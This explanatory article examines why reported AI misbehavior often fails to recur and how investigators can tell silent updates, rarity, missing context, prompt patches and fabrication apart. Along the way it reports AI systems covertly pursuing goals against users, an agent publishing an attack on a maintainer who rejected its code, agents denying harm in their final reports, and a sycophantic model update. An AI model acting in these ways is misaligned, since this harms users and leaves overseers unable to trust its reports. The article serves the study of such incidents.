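# Why a reported AI misbehavior does not recur, and how to tell the causes apart

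## What a report that does not recur can mean

A report of AI misbehavior is a claim that an AI system did something it should not have done. The system may be a chatbot or an agent, a program in which a language model calls tools such as a mailbox or a command line. Many reports reach the public as transcripts, records of what a user sent and what came back, often as screenshots. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts from the social network X and counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system seemed to covertly pursue goals against its user's wishes, or did something similar. Other people often try to reproduce the reported behavior, and often it does not recur.

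In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot called Larkspur to shorten a cover letter, and it replies that it has already emailed the draft to her current employer. She posts a screenshot on Monday. By Friday, ten readers have pasted the same request into the app, and each has received only a shorter cover letter. Some commenters call the screenshot a fake, and others accuse the company of quietly fixing the problem. The ten attempts provide little evidence for either claim, for reasons that start with how a chatbot produces its output.

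### From a typed sentence to an output

When a user presses Enter, the app sends the model one long text, called the context, which is the model's entire input. It usually begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or operator that the user does not normally see. Earlier turns of the conversation follow, along with any notes the app has saved about the user (its "memory") and results from tools such as web search. The user's new message comes near the end. Larkspur's ten testers copied one sentence of that text, the only one they could see.

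The company's servers then route the context to a machine that runs the model. A public model name refers to a service whose parts can change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the usual parts: model weights, system prompts, the retrieval pipeline, misuse classifiers, inference settings, hardware and serving software. Together these make up the configuration, which is everything on the developer's side that shapes the output. Providers often change parts without changing the public name, and they also run staged rollouts and A/B tests. Two people who type the same sentence in the same minute may therefore reach different configurations.

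The model uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in the given context. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. This random choice is called sampling, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely token. An unlikely token early in a reply can change everything after it. Safety filters may then block or replace the reply before the user sees it.

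An agent works in a loop. The model may output a command, the surrounding software runs it, and the result joins the context for the next step, so small differences between runs accumulate. The software may also rewrite the context. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports about agents, describes a case where the software condensed a long session into a short note and left out file edits the agent had already made.

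### Five explanations

**Silent update.** The developer has changed the model or the way it serves the model without announcing the change or giving the model a new public name. In April 2025, users of ChatGPT noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI later traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, and it rolled the change back within four days. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, the label stayed "GPT-4o", so someone who complained on the second day and someone who checked a week later would have used different models under the same name. Developers who build on a model face a similar problem when they call it by an alias, a name that the provider may point to a newer version at any time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes this habit as a defect because an application's behavior can change while its code stays the same. It recommends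 using a pinned snapshot, a dated identifier that the provider presents as unchanging.

**The behavior may be rare.** In this case nothing has changed, and the behavior has a low misbehavior rate, the share of runs in a given configuration and context in which it appears. Suppose Larkspur makes its false claim about email once in 100,000 conversations and holds ten million conversations a day. About a hundred people a day would see the claim, but ten testers would almost certainly miss it. Software engineers see a milder form of this in flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on identical code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) argues that random sampling gives agents the same property, and that a developer looking at one failure may be unable to tell whether it came from a real defect, random sampling or a condition in the environment.

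When the cause is **missing context**, the output was real but depended on text that the report leaves out. The Larkspur user may have spent the previous hour on a comic story about a treacherous secretary, or the app's memory may have held a note about her employer. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* explains that bugs in agents can be hard to reproduce because they may need a long context, a complicated workspace and a particular sequence of model outputs. Some of the missing context cannot be restored. NewsGuard, which audits chatbots for false news claims, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating an audit later will probably give different outputs. The causes it names include updates, location, language, prior conversation and changes to the web, since chatbots begin to cite debunkings once somebody has written them.

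**Patched system prompt.** The developer has edited the hidden instructions, either to suppress a behavior or to remove a line that caused it. This explanation is separate from other silent updates because the weights stay the same, so the tendency may survive in the model and reappear wherever the new instructions are absent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how GPT-5.5 picked up a habit of mentioning goblins during training, and how OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding agent. The company also published a command for users who want the goblins back. Removing a line can also stop a behavior. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced claims about violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification"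 of the system prompt in the early hours of May 14. This is the company's own account, though it did later publish its prompts on GitHub.

**Fabricated report.** The exchange never took place, or somebody altered the text. In June 2024 a post on X appeared to expose a Russian troll account through a ChatGPT error message about expired credits. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concludes that the message could not have come from its models, because its code snippet was not valid JSON (a standard data format) and got the model's name wrong. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check whether a snippet is valid JSON. OpenAI's models had, however, written earlier posts by the same account. A fabricated report is weak evidence of what a model can or can't do, since a forger may depict something that the model does on other days. A screenshot that crops out the user's own request for a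 nasty reply, whether on purpose or not, belongs under missing context, because the system did produce the words.

The misbehavior may also have gone unnoticed in the ten attempts that looked clean. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* counts 108 "silent errors", in which an agent seems to work normally and returns a fluent answer, but the result is wrong. The evidence may be in a tool log that nobody opened. If Larkspur can send email, a tester who read only the shortened letter has not checked whether it sent any.

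### Explanations that combine

More than one cause can apply to the same report. Larkspur's false claim could be rare, depend on a stored memory, and have prompted a new line in the system prompt on Wednesday. Any one of these would have been enough to keep the ten testers from seeing it.

For weeks in 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that neither the company's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem at first. Anthropic eventually found three separate causes. On March 4 it had lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, and it reversed this on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, making the software discard the model's earlier reasoning at every turn from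 then on. It fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added a system prompt line that limited the length of replies, and it removed the line on April 20.

A tester who opened a fresh session would never have encountered the idle-session bug, and someone who called the model directly through Anthropic's API, the programming interface for developers, would have encountered none of the three bugs. Two unrelated experiments also made the idle-session bug harder for Anthropic's own staff to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions even when staff tested external builds. The company had full access to its own code and still took more than a week to confirm the cause.

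Causes can also combine. The political scientist Andrew Bennett gives the example of a sneeze in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*. Allergies, a cold and sudden bright light can each cause one, alone or together, so proof of the bright light does not necessarily make the cold less likely. Similarly, a patch to Larkspur's system prompt with a known date does not rule out that the behavior had also been rare.

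### The traces to look for

Several explanations can account for a misbehavior that does not recur, but they predict different evidence, which an investigator can check. The investigator can test whether the record is authentic and look at version records, such as dated model names and the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI's interface has returned to identify the backend configuration. To test whether the model has changed, the investigator can compare today's outputs with a stored baseline, as the monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does every few hours. The investigator can also restore the missing context, count how many times the same input was sent again, and compare the dates of reports with the dates of fixes. The table lists the evidence to expect if each explanation is the only cause.

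| Explanation | Authenticity | Version records | Tests for model change | Restored context | Counted reruns | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Record holds up | Public name unchanged; backend code may differ | Outputs depart from the earlier baseline | Behavior stays absent on the new version | Close to zero now; higher on the old version, if it is still available | Reports thin out after the change |
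| Rarity | Record holds up | No relevant difference | No change | Same low rate as before | An occasional hit, given enough runs | Reports scattered, with no break |
| Missing context | Record genuine but incomplete | No relevant difference | No change | Behavior returns | Close to zero with the bare prompt | Reports follow a shared setup more than a date |
| Patched system prompt | Record holds up | Model name unchanged; prompt text differs | Change in the app, none through the API without the app's prompt | Returns under the old prompt, stays away under the new one | Lower in the app than before the edit | Reports thin out after the edit |
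| Fabricated report | Flaws in the record, unless the forgery is good | Model name or format may not fit the date | No change | Behavior stays absent, unless the model happens to do it anyway | Usually zero | No independent reports from before the post spread |

Some tests give the same result under several explanations. Testing whether the model has changed cannot distinguish a rare behavior from missing context or a fabricated report, because none of these involves a change to the model. Rerunning the prompt alone gives roughly the same result under every explanation, and the Larkspur testers ran no other check.

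### Why "it did not happen again" weighs so little

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if explanation A is true) / P(evidence if explanation B is true)

The updated odds of A against B are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

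If the Larkspur behavior is merely rare and appears once in 200 runs, ten reruns would all come back clean about 95% of the time. Under a silent update, missing context, a patched prompt or a fabricated report, ten clean reruns are nearly certain, say 99% to allow for coincidence. Clean reruns are therefore only about 1.04 times as likely under fabrication as under rarity (0.99 / 0.95). Someone who began by giving each of the five explanations a 20% chance, and treated them as mutually exclusive to simplify the calculation, would end with fabrication at 20.2% and rarity at 19.3%. The clean reruns would add only 0.2 percentage points to the probability that the report was fake, as some commenters claimed.

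The ten attempts count heavily against a sixth possibility, that Larkspur made the claim in half of all runs from the bare prompt and still does. Ten clean runs would then have a probability of about 0.001, so the result favors each of the five explanations over this one by roughly a thousand to one. A failed repeat can rule out a common, unchanged, easily triggered behavior, but it does little to rank the remaining explanations. Ristea and Mavroudis reach a similar conclusion about research on hosted models. Because a hosted system can change while keeping the same name, a failed attempt to reproduce a finding cannot show whether the claim was wrong, the method differed or the system changed. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that doubt remains even after rebuilding the whole incident, because the fault may lie in the model, the report or the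 rebuild.

In Bennett's worked example, an investigator gives an explanation a 40% chance, then finds evidence that would turn up 20% of the time if the explanation were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Because the evidence is four times as likely if the explanation is true, finding it raises the chance to 73%. Finding nothing would have lowered the chance only to 36%, because the evidence would usually be missing either way.

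Researchers who reconstruct single events call this a smoking-gun test. A hoop test instead checks for a trace that an explanation must leave if it is true. According to *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation and passing only leaves it possible, whereas passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation and failing only weakens it. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, and Bennett goes further, arguing that no evidence makes an explanation wholly certain or impossible.

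Timing is a typical hoop test. The evaluation guide BetterEvaluation gives the example that a possible cause must come before its outcome. If a silent update explains the Larkspur case, the update must fall between the Monday screenshot and the testers' attempts. A company record showing no change that week would nearly rule out this explanation, but a record showing some change would support it only slightly, because providers change hosted systems routinely. A smoking gun for a patched prompt would be a line, added on Wednesday, telling Larkspur never to claim that it has sent an email, since few companies would write that line for any other reason. If no such line turns up, a patch is still possible, because the company may have edited a prompt that it does not publish.

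## Checking that the reported exchange took place

Ten clean reruns barely change the relative odds of the explanations, so an investigator does better to start with the record that came with the report. For Larkspur, the record is one screenshot. It may show a reply the chatbot really gave, a reply somebody edited, or a real reply that the user had secretly told the chatbot to give. Even a real reply would not show that Larkspur emailed anyone, because a model can make false statements about its own actions. The investigator therefore has to check both whether the system returned these words and whether the event they describe happened.

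### Records ranked by how hard they are to fake

The table runs from the easiest record to forge to the hardest.

| Record | What a forger needs | What it establishes if genuine | What to save first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retyped text | A keyboard | That somebody made the claim | The post and its time |
| Screenshot | A browser or an image editor | What one screen showed at one moment | The original image, uncropped |
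| Screen recording | A page altered before or during the recording | The order of the turns, and whatever the user scrolled past | The whole video |
| Account data export | A text editor and some care | The conversation as the provider stored it, with some of the user's settings | The whole download, unopened |
| Provider share link | Control over the provider's website | That the provider's system holds these words as a conversation | An archived copy of the page |
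| Request identifier matched to the developer's logs | The developer's help | The input, the output and the time, as the developer logged them | The identifier and the exact time |
| Side effect held by a third party | Access to the third party's system, or a person who does the deed by hand | That the event happened, and when | The third party's own log |

Screenshots are easy to forge. Desktop browsers include developer tools that let a visitor rewrite any text on the page, and a screenshot taken afterwards still has the right fonts and buttons. A recording that opens with a page reload and then scrolls down from the first message prevents this, because the reload fetches the original text again. However, a browser extension could rewrite the text after every reload, so a recording only makes forgery somewhat harder.

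Faked screenshots of AI products have circulated before. In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above its search results, and screenshots of absurd answers spread within days. At the end of that month Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that many of the widely shared screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice Google had never displayed, but that some of the odd answers were real. She suggested that anyone who came across such a screenshot run the search themselves. The Larkspur readers ran the same test, and it was no more decisive for AI Overviews than it was for them, because Google was changing the feature in those weeks.

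### What a share link proves

Many chatbots let a user publish a conversation as a web page on the provider's own site. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who collected such links along with screenshots, write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked" and are therefore highly reliable evidence. This holds for the words on the page, because making ChatGPT's site display a sentence that ChatGPT never returned would require breaking into OpenAI's systems. But a viewer must open the link and check the domain, because a screenshot of a share page can be faked like any other screenshot.

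A shared ChatGPT link may not show the whole exchange. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can share a single response without the request that led to it. A link from a personal account shows the conversation as it was when the user created or last updated the link, so it may omit a later turn in which the user explains the joke or the model corrects itself. The user can also update the link after other people have begun to discuss it. By default, conversation links do not identify who had the conversation.

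A link shared from a company account may be useless to an outsider, since only members of the same workspace can open it. OpenAI's help pages also conflict on whether such a link includes messages added after sharing. The general page warns that it can, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* states that later messages stay out until the user updates the link. An investigator inside the workspace should note when they read the conversation.

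A user can also tell the model what to say. The crude way is to type the instruction into the chat and share only the reply. A less visible way is to put it in custom instructions, which ChatGPT takes into account in every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* confirms that viewers of a shared link do not see them. Free accounts allow 1,500 characters and most paid accounts allow 5,000, which is enough for "when I ask about a cover letter, say that you have emailed it to my employer". Someone could save that line, ask for a shorter cover letter, publish the complete conversation and delete the line. The published conversation would be genuine, but the reply would look unprompted.

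It is still worth asking for the link. Suppose, for illustration, that half of users with a genuine exchange would supply a share link on request, but only 1% of people with a doctored picture could. If each of the five explanations starts at 20%, a link that matches the screenshot cuts fabrication to about 0.5% and raises each of the other four to about 25%. If no link arrives, fabrication rises only to 33%, because plenty of honest users have deleted the chat or don't want strangers to read the rest. A matching link doesn't help distinguish between missing context, rarity, a silent update and a patched prompt. It therefore can't expose a staged reply, which counts as missing context here.

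### Exports, request identifiers and the developer's logs

An account data export, the copy of their own data that a user can download, can reveal hidden instructions because OpenAI includes custom instructions in it. OpenAI also says that earlier versions of the instructions stay in the chat history until the user clears the conversations they belong to, which would make the trick above harder to hide from someone who gets the full history. On the same help page, OpenAI says both that changes to the instructions apply immediately to existing conversations and that they affect only future ones, so an investigator shouldn't assume that the same instructions applied throughout a conversation.

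An investigator can also use the export to match a public link to a conversation in the account. According to OpenAI's *Data Export*, the file lists each shared conversation with its identifier, the identifier of the underlying conversation, its title and its anonymity setting. Users of a ChatGPT Business workspace cannot export their data.

I rank the export below the link, even though it contains more information, because the user could edit the text file before handing it over. The export is much stronger evidence if the user requests and opens it during a video call with the investigator.

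Developers who call a model through its API usually get a request identifier with each response, a code that the provider can look up in its logs. A code in a screenshot doesn't prove that the exchange took place, because a forger can type one. But if the provider finds the matching log entry, the entry can show the text the model received, including the parts the user never saw, and the text the model returned.

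An outsider can't check a reported exchange against the log, because only the developer holds the log and decides whether to search it and what to publish. A denial is also hard to weigh, because the developer may have searched the wrong account, the entry may have expired, and an accused company has a reason to deny the report. OpenAI's case against the supposed Russian error message avoided this problem because it needed no logs. Outsiders also can't see the system prompt, saved memories or safety filters that shaped a reply, or tell from a transcript whether the user staged the exchange.

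Some records disappear sooner than others, and users can delete the ones they control in seconds. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation or account also removes the share link, so the investigator should archive the shared page before contacting anyone, since a nervous user may take it down. OpenAI notes that a viewer who continues a shared conversation gets a private copy in their own account, which survives the deletion of the link. This copy is a decent backup, but it is weaker evidence for a third person than an independent web archive. The investigator should then ask the user to delete nothing and to download an export. The investigator should also send the developer the request identifier and exact time on the same day, because providers don't keep logs forever. Mail servers, code hosts and databases also keep records for limited periods, so the investigator should contact their operators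 early too.

### Judging thousands of screenshots by plausibility

Collecting exports for thousands of reports is impractical. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London instead screened posts by how believable they looked. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word for scheming or for alarm, and included an image or a chatbot link, and found 3,391,950. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, kept 183,420 of them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images of each remaining post and scored it on a scale that runs to 9. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left the 698 incidents.

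The study lists four ways a report can mislead. The transcript may be fake, or it may be genuine while the user's description of it is false or exaggerated. It may show an ordinary error presented as scheming, or it may come from an experiment rather than a deployed product. To catch fakes, the scoring prompt gives lower scores to the kinds of material they tend to appear with, such as promotions, scams, memes and jokes, and includes a question about whether the evidence is plausible. That should catch many careless forgeries, but one written like an ordinary bug report would probably get through.

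Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which requires clear evidence in a transcript or screenshot but allows "some credibility concerns". Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and one scored 8. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib after he rejected its code. Both the post and the rejected code were public.

To test the scoring, two expert reviewers rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70 on quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the reviewers' consensus, which is probably slightly too high because the team chose it for doing best of nine models on the same 52 posts. The bigger limitation is that nobody knew which posts were authentic.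 Two reviewers fooled by the same forged picture would still agree, so kappa doesn't measure the error rate on fakes.

The team accepts that some inauthentic reports remain, and compares its data to the British Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report their own reactions to medicines. The comparison is fair for spotting trends but helps little with a single case like Larkspur, where a score of 5 or 6 would mean only that a careful reader found the screenshot believable.

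### Tracing a report back to its best source

Wang and colleagues used fewer reports and checked each one. Before rebuilding any incident for their ROGUE-AI project, they had AI agents compare each of 253 incident records with the most detailed source available, and a person decided the cases where no agent could confirm a source. They preferred, in order, the company's own account of what went wrong, a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, the victim's account and, last, news coverage alone.

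Of 253 records, 168 were confirmed as they stood, 76 were confirmed after a correction, 7 remained unconfirmed, and 2 (under 1%) conflicted with their sources. About three in ten had an error, usually in a number, a date or the model's name. A wrong model name or date is serious for someone trying to repeat a misbehavior, because every later test will run on the wrong system. The low rate of contradicted records probably doesn't carry over to screenshots on social media, because most of these incidents had already appeared in the press, a company post or a security notice before anyone collected them.

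One of the two contradicted records concerned a Swedish television show. According to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The files really were gone, so checking only whether they had been deleted would not have exposed the mistake. Companies, by contrast, can have an incentive to play down their AI's role. After press reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage by deleting and recreating an environment, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both accounts can be true, and a company's postmortem ranks first among the sources more for its detail than for its neutrality.

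### An agent's account of its own actions

An agent's account of what it did can leave out or deny harm it caused. Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents using synthetic data, and a program inspected the files, database rows and sent mail after each session to decide whether harm had occurred. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 (37%). These rates come from situations chosen because an agent had once gone wrong in them, so they don't show how often agents misreport harm in ordinary use.

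Errors in the other direction matter for Larkspur, whose reply claimed an action that may never have happened. A message on the employer's mail server, sent from Larkspur's systems at the time in the screenshot, would be much stronger evidence than any picture of the chat. The absence of such a message would suggest that the chatbot made a false claim, which is also misbehavior but of a different kind. Logs can be misleading too. Anyone can set the author name and date on a code commit, for instance, so the time at which the hosting service received it is better evidence. Logs may also fail to distinguish an agent's actions from those of a person using the same password.

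### When a person writes the agent's lines

That last weakness appeared on a large scale at Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents there seemed to debate their own consciousness, found a religion and plan private channels hidden from humans, and screenshots spread widely. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who checked the three most viral screenshots about private communication traced two to human accounts that marketed messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared another Moltbook post. Business Today (2026), citing an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that a person pretending to be a bot wrote it.

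A third party's record is only as reliable as its control over who can write to it. Even for a post that did exist, Moltbook's own database is weak evidence of who wrote it, because the security company Wiz found the database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how a person could publish as an "AI agent" with one basic web request, and counts about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he could also edit any existing post, and that nobody can verify whether an agent or a person wrote one.

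In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell from posting times whether agents were acting on their own or under human direction. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person giving it orders would make the intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean, which is 0 for a perfectly regular account. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li reads the 15.3% below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced. The remaining 82% of all accounts had too few posts to classify.

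Li also traced six viral themes to their first posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the six originators by timing, and few accounts were regular. If the four had been picked at random from the classifiable accounts, the chance that none was regular would still have been about 51% (0.847⁴).

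The study has no posts of known authorship to test against, so it relies on a natural experiment. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, and every agent needed a new login when it returned. Li writes that human-operated accounts came back first, citing irregular timing in 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, against 36.9% overall. Elsewhere, Li contradicts this by attributing a rise in regularly timed accounts after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before their human operators did. The paper also puts the outage at 44 hours, although its own start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

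Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that an account posting exactly on the half-hour, day and night for a week, is almost certainly a machine, but not that irregular timing proves a human author. An agent may also wake when another agent mentions it, wait out a rate limit, or go quiet because its owner closed a laptop. Lewis instead looked for comments posted faster than anyone could type. One agent, eudaemon_0, published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. Another, Dominus, posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Dominus had also written a post on error correction across different fields, which fits Li's description of the post that began the consciousness theme. Li had thought that post consistent with "careful human composition".

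*Form Without Function* (2026) also shows that automated accounts can easily have irregular timing. Of the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of its data, 99 had irregular timing, and one had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because Li left out comments, which agents often write in reaction to others, and because the busiest accounts will naturally include many automated ones.

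Posting speed is ambiguous evidence too. Li found four accounts that produced 32.4% of the comments, with gaps of around a tenth of a second or less, and concluded that one person ran them as a bot farm. Lewis takes gaps like these as a sign that no human was controlling the posts. The gaps show only that software submitted the text. That software may have been an agent choosing its own words, an agent following an order its owner typed a minute earlier, or a script posting text that somebody had written by hand. Telling these apart would require the instructions on the owner's computer or rented server, which neither Moltbook nor its readers can see.

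## Finding out which system answered

Even an authentic record may not show which system produced it. Suppose the Larkspur user's screenshot has "Larkspur 4" at the top of the window, and all ten testers also selected "Larkspur 4". A provider can change the system behind a public name, so the testers may have used a different system from hers.

### What each identifier fixes

A report may include several kinds of evidence about which version answered. A screenshot from an app often contains only the first kind in this table, while a developer's log may contain most of them.

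| Evidence | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the app | The product, and usually the model family | The version behind the name, the system prompt, the server |
| Alias | The model line the caller asked for | Which snapshot the alias pointed to at that moment |
| Pinned snapshot | The weights, if the provider keeps its promise | Routing, safety filters, sampling code, hardware |
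| Model field in an API response | The model that answered, according to the provider | How the provider served that model |
| System fingerprint | One backend configuration, under a code with no published key | Whether a different code means a different model |
| App version | The software on the user's side, with its defaults | Everything on the provider's servers |
| Region or host | The group of machines, if the provider guarantees it | Differences between machines in the group |
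| Account tier | Which models the plan includes | Whether a rollout or experiment had reached the account |
| Time | Which dated changes had already begun | Whether a gradual change had reached this user |

The name in the app is the weakest of these clues to which system answered. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and its API and kept the name, so screenshots from the day before and the day after could show the same label but come from different models.

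An alias is designed to change which model it points to. OpenAI offers developers the alias chat-latest, which points to a model it currently uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. The description of the alias has also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in June to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers by August. A log that contains only "chat-latest" is therefore of little use for identifying the model without a date. Even a date may not be enough. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release, so for several days an alias could have pointed to either version.

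An investigator can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a pinned snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. At OpenAI, gpt-5.6 has no date and is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the model setting may contain an alias, a full model name or a cloud platform's own identifier, such as a deployment name on Microsoft Foundry. If a user copies that setting into a bug report, somebody may still have to look up which model it referred to.

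A pinned snapshot does not fix everything that affects a model's answers. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model identifier, but says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. It calls an infrastructure update the most likely cause when a previously stable identifier starts to behave differently. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers to rerun their evaluations. A September 23 report that GPT-6 Sol had misread a chart could therefore have been correct even if a tester who tried the same chart a week later found nothing wrong.

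The fields in an API response are better evidence than the developer's settings because the provider's server fills them in. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists a response identifier, a creation time to the second, the model used, the service tier (the class of processing, such as standard or priority) and the system fingerprint. The service tier used can differ from the one the developer requested, so an investigator should ask for the response itself.

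### How much a system fingerprint can show

OpenAI introduced the system fingerprint in November 2023, together with a "seed" setting that makes sampling as repeatable as the company can manage. OpenAI told developers in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) that if the fingerprint changed, they might see different outputs because of changes on its systems. But a developer who tried to log model changes with the fingerprint, as if it were a version number, got two different fingerprints from four calls to gpt-3.5-turbo, according to the OpenAI forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*.

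Ristea and Mavroudis tested the idea on a much larger scale, after first defining what a stable identifier would have to do. They treat an identifier as a handle that leads to a configuration. In their notation, r(i; c) is the configuration that somebody reaches by using identifier i in circumstances c, and C is the whole range of circumstances in which people want to rely on the identifier, such as a time window, a region or a group of users. The identifier is stable over C if

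r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where s is a single configuration. It is unstable if it leads to more than one "materially different" configuration. A claim about a system is "bound" if its identifier is stable over the range in which people use the claim and leads to an actual configuration. An unbound claim may still be true of the system somebody tested, but nobody can reliably get back to that system to check. If Larkspur's developer changed the configuration on Wednesday, a claim about "Larkspur 4" based on Monday's screenshot is unbound by Friday.

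The version control system Git has identifiers that differ in how reliably they refer to the same thing. Git computes a commit's identifier from its content, so the identifier can't come to refer to different content. A branch name moves whenever somebody adds work, much like a model alias. A tag is supposed to stay on one commit, but someone can move it. A pinned model snapshot is closest to a tag, since its stability depends on the provider keeping its promise not to change it.

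To test the system fingerprint, Ristea and Mavroudis sent requests to six OpenAI model names between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent the requests in batches of 100, using the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed, from one account and one internet address in the United States. Each name received 116 batches, for a total of 69,600 requests. Because they kept everything constant on their side, any variation in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's side.

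| Model name | Type | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Pinned | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Pinned | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Pinned | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Pinned | 77 | 14.8% |

No model name came close to having a single fingerprint, and the pinned snapshots were only somewhat steadier than the aliases. The last column also limits how strongly a changed fingerprint can indicate a changed model. The chance that two randomly chosen responses share a fingerprint is the sum of the squared shares, which can't exceed the largest share. For gpt-4o-2024-08-06, at least 89.8% of random pairs would have different fingerprints. If the model stayed the same for those two months, a mismatch is at most 1.11 times as likely after a model change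 as without one (1 / 0.898). For gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest of the six, the ratio is at most 1.23. Requests sent minutes apart may match more often than requests from different weeks, but the paper gives no breakdown by day.

A matching fingerprint is much stronger evidence. Two of the pinned snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, shared no fingerprints with any other name in the survey. The only overlaps were between an alias and a snapshot. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or 94% of that snapshot's set, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed there. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, or 95.7% of that snapshot's set. An investigator whose fingerprint matches the one in a report has therefore probably reached the same snapshot. The investigator should still copy the original request settings, because the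 fingerprint also depends on them.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no endpoint they examined, pinned or not, was stable enough to serve as a reference. Their data support this for the fingerprint, but don't show that OpenAI changed the weights behind a pinned name. They counted fingerprints and didn't compare the replies, so they couldn't determine whether the configurations differed materially, as the definition of instability requires. A new fingerprint could reflect different hardware that gives nearly the same answers. They describe the variation as noise that a test for model change has to tolerate. Because they used one account in one place, their data also don't show whether fingerprints differ between regions or customers.

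The fingerprint may soon matter less. Ristea and Mavroudis note that OpenAI now marks it as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer Responses API. OpenAI requires developers to use that API for tool calls with GPT-6 Astra, so reports about agents built on that model will probably have no fingerprint. Microsoft also returns a fingerprint with OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Ristea and Mavroudis propose getting a dependable identifier by having providers run models inside secure hardware that signs each output together with a code for the exact weights and settings. This would require the provider's cooperation, and they acknowledge that much of the infrastructure doesn't exist yet.

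### Same name, same minute, different system

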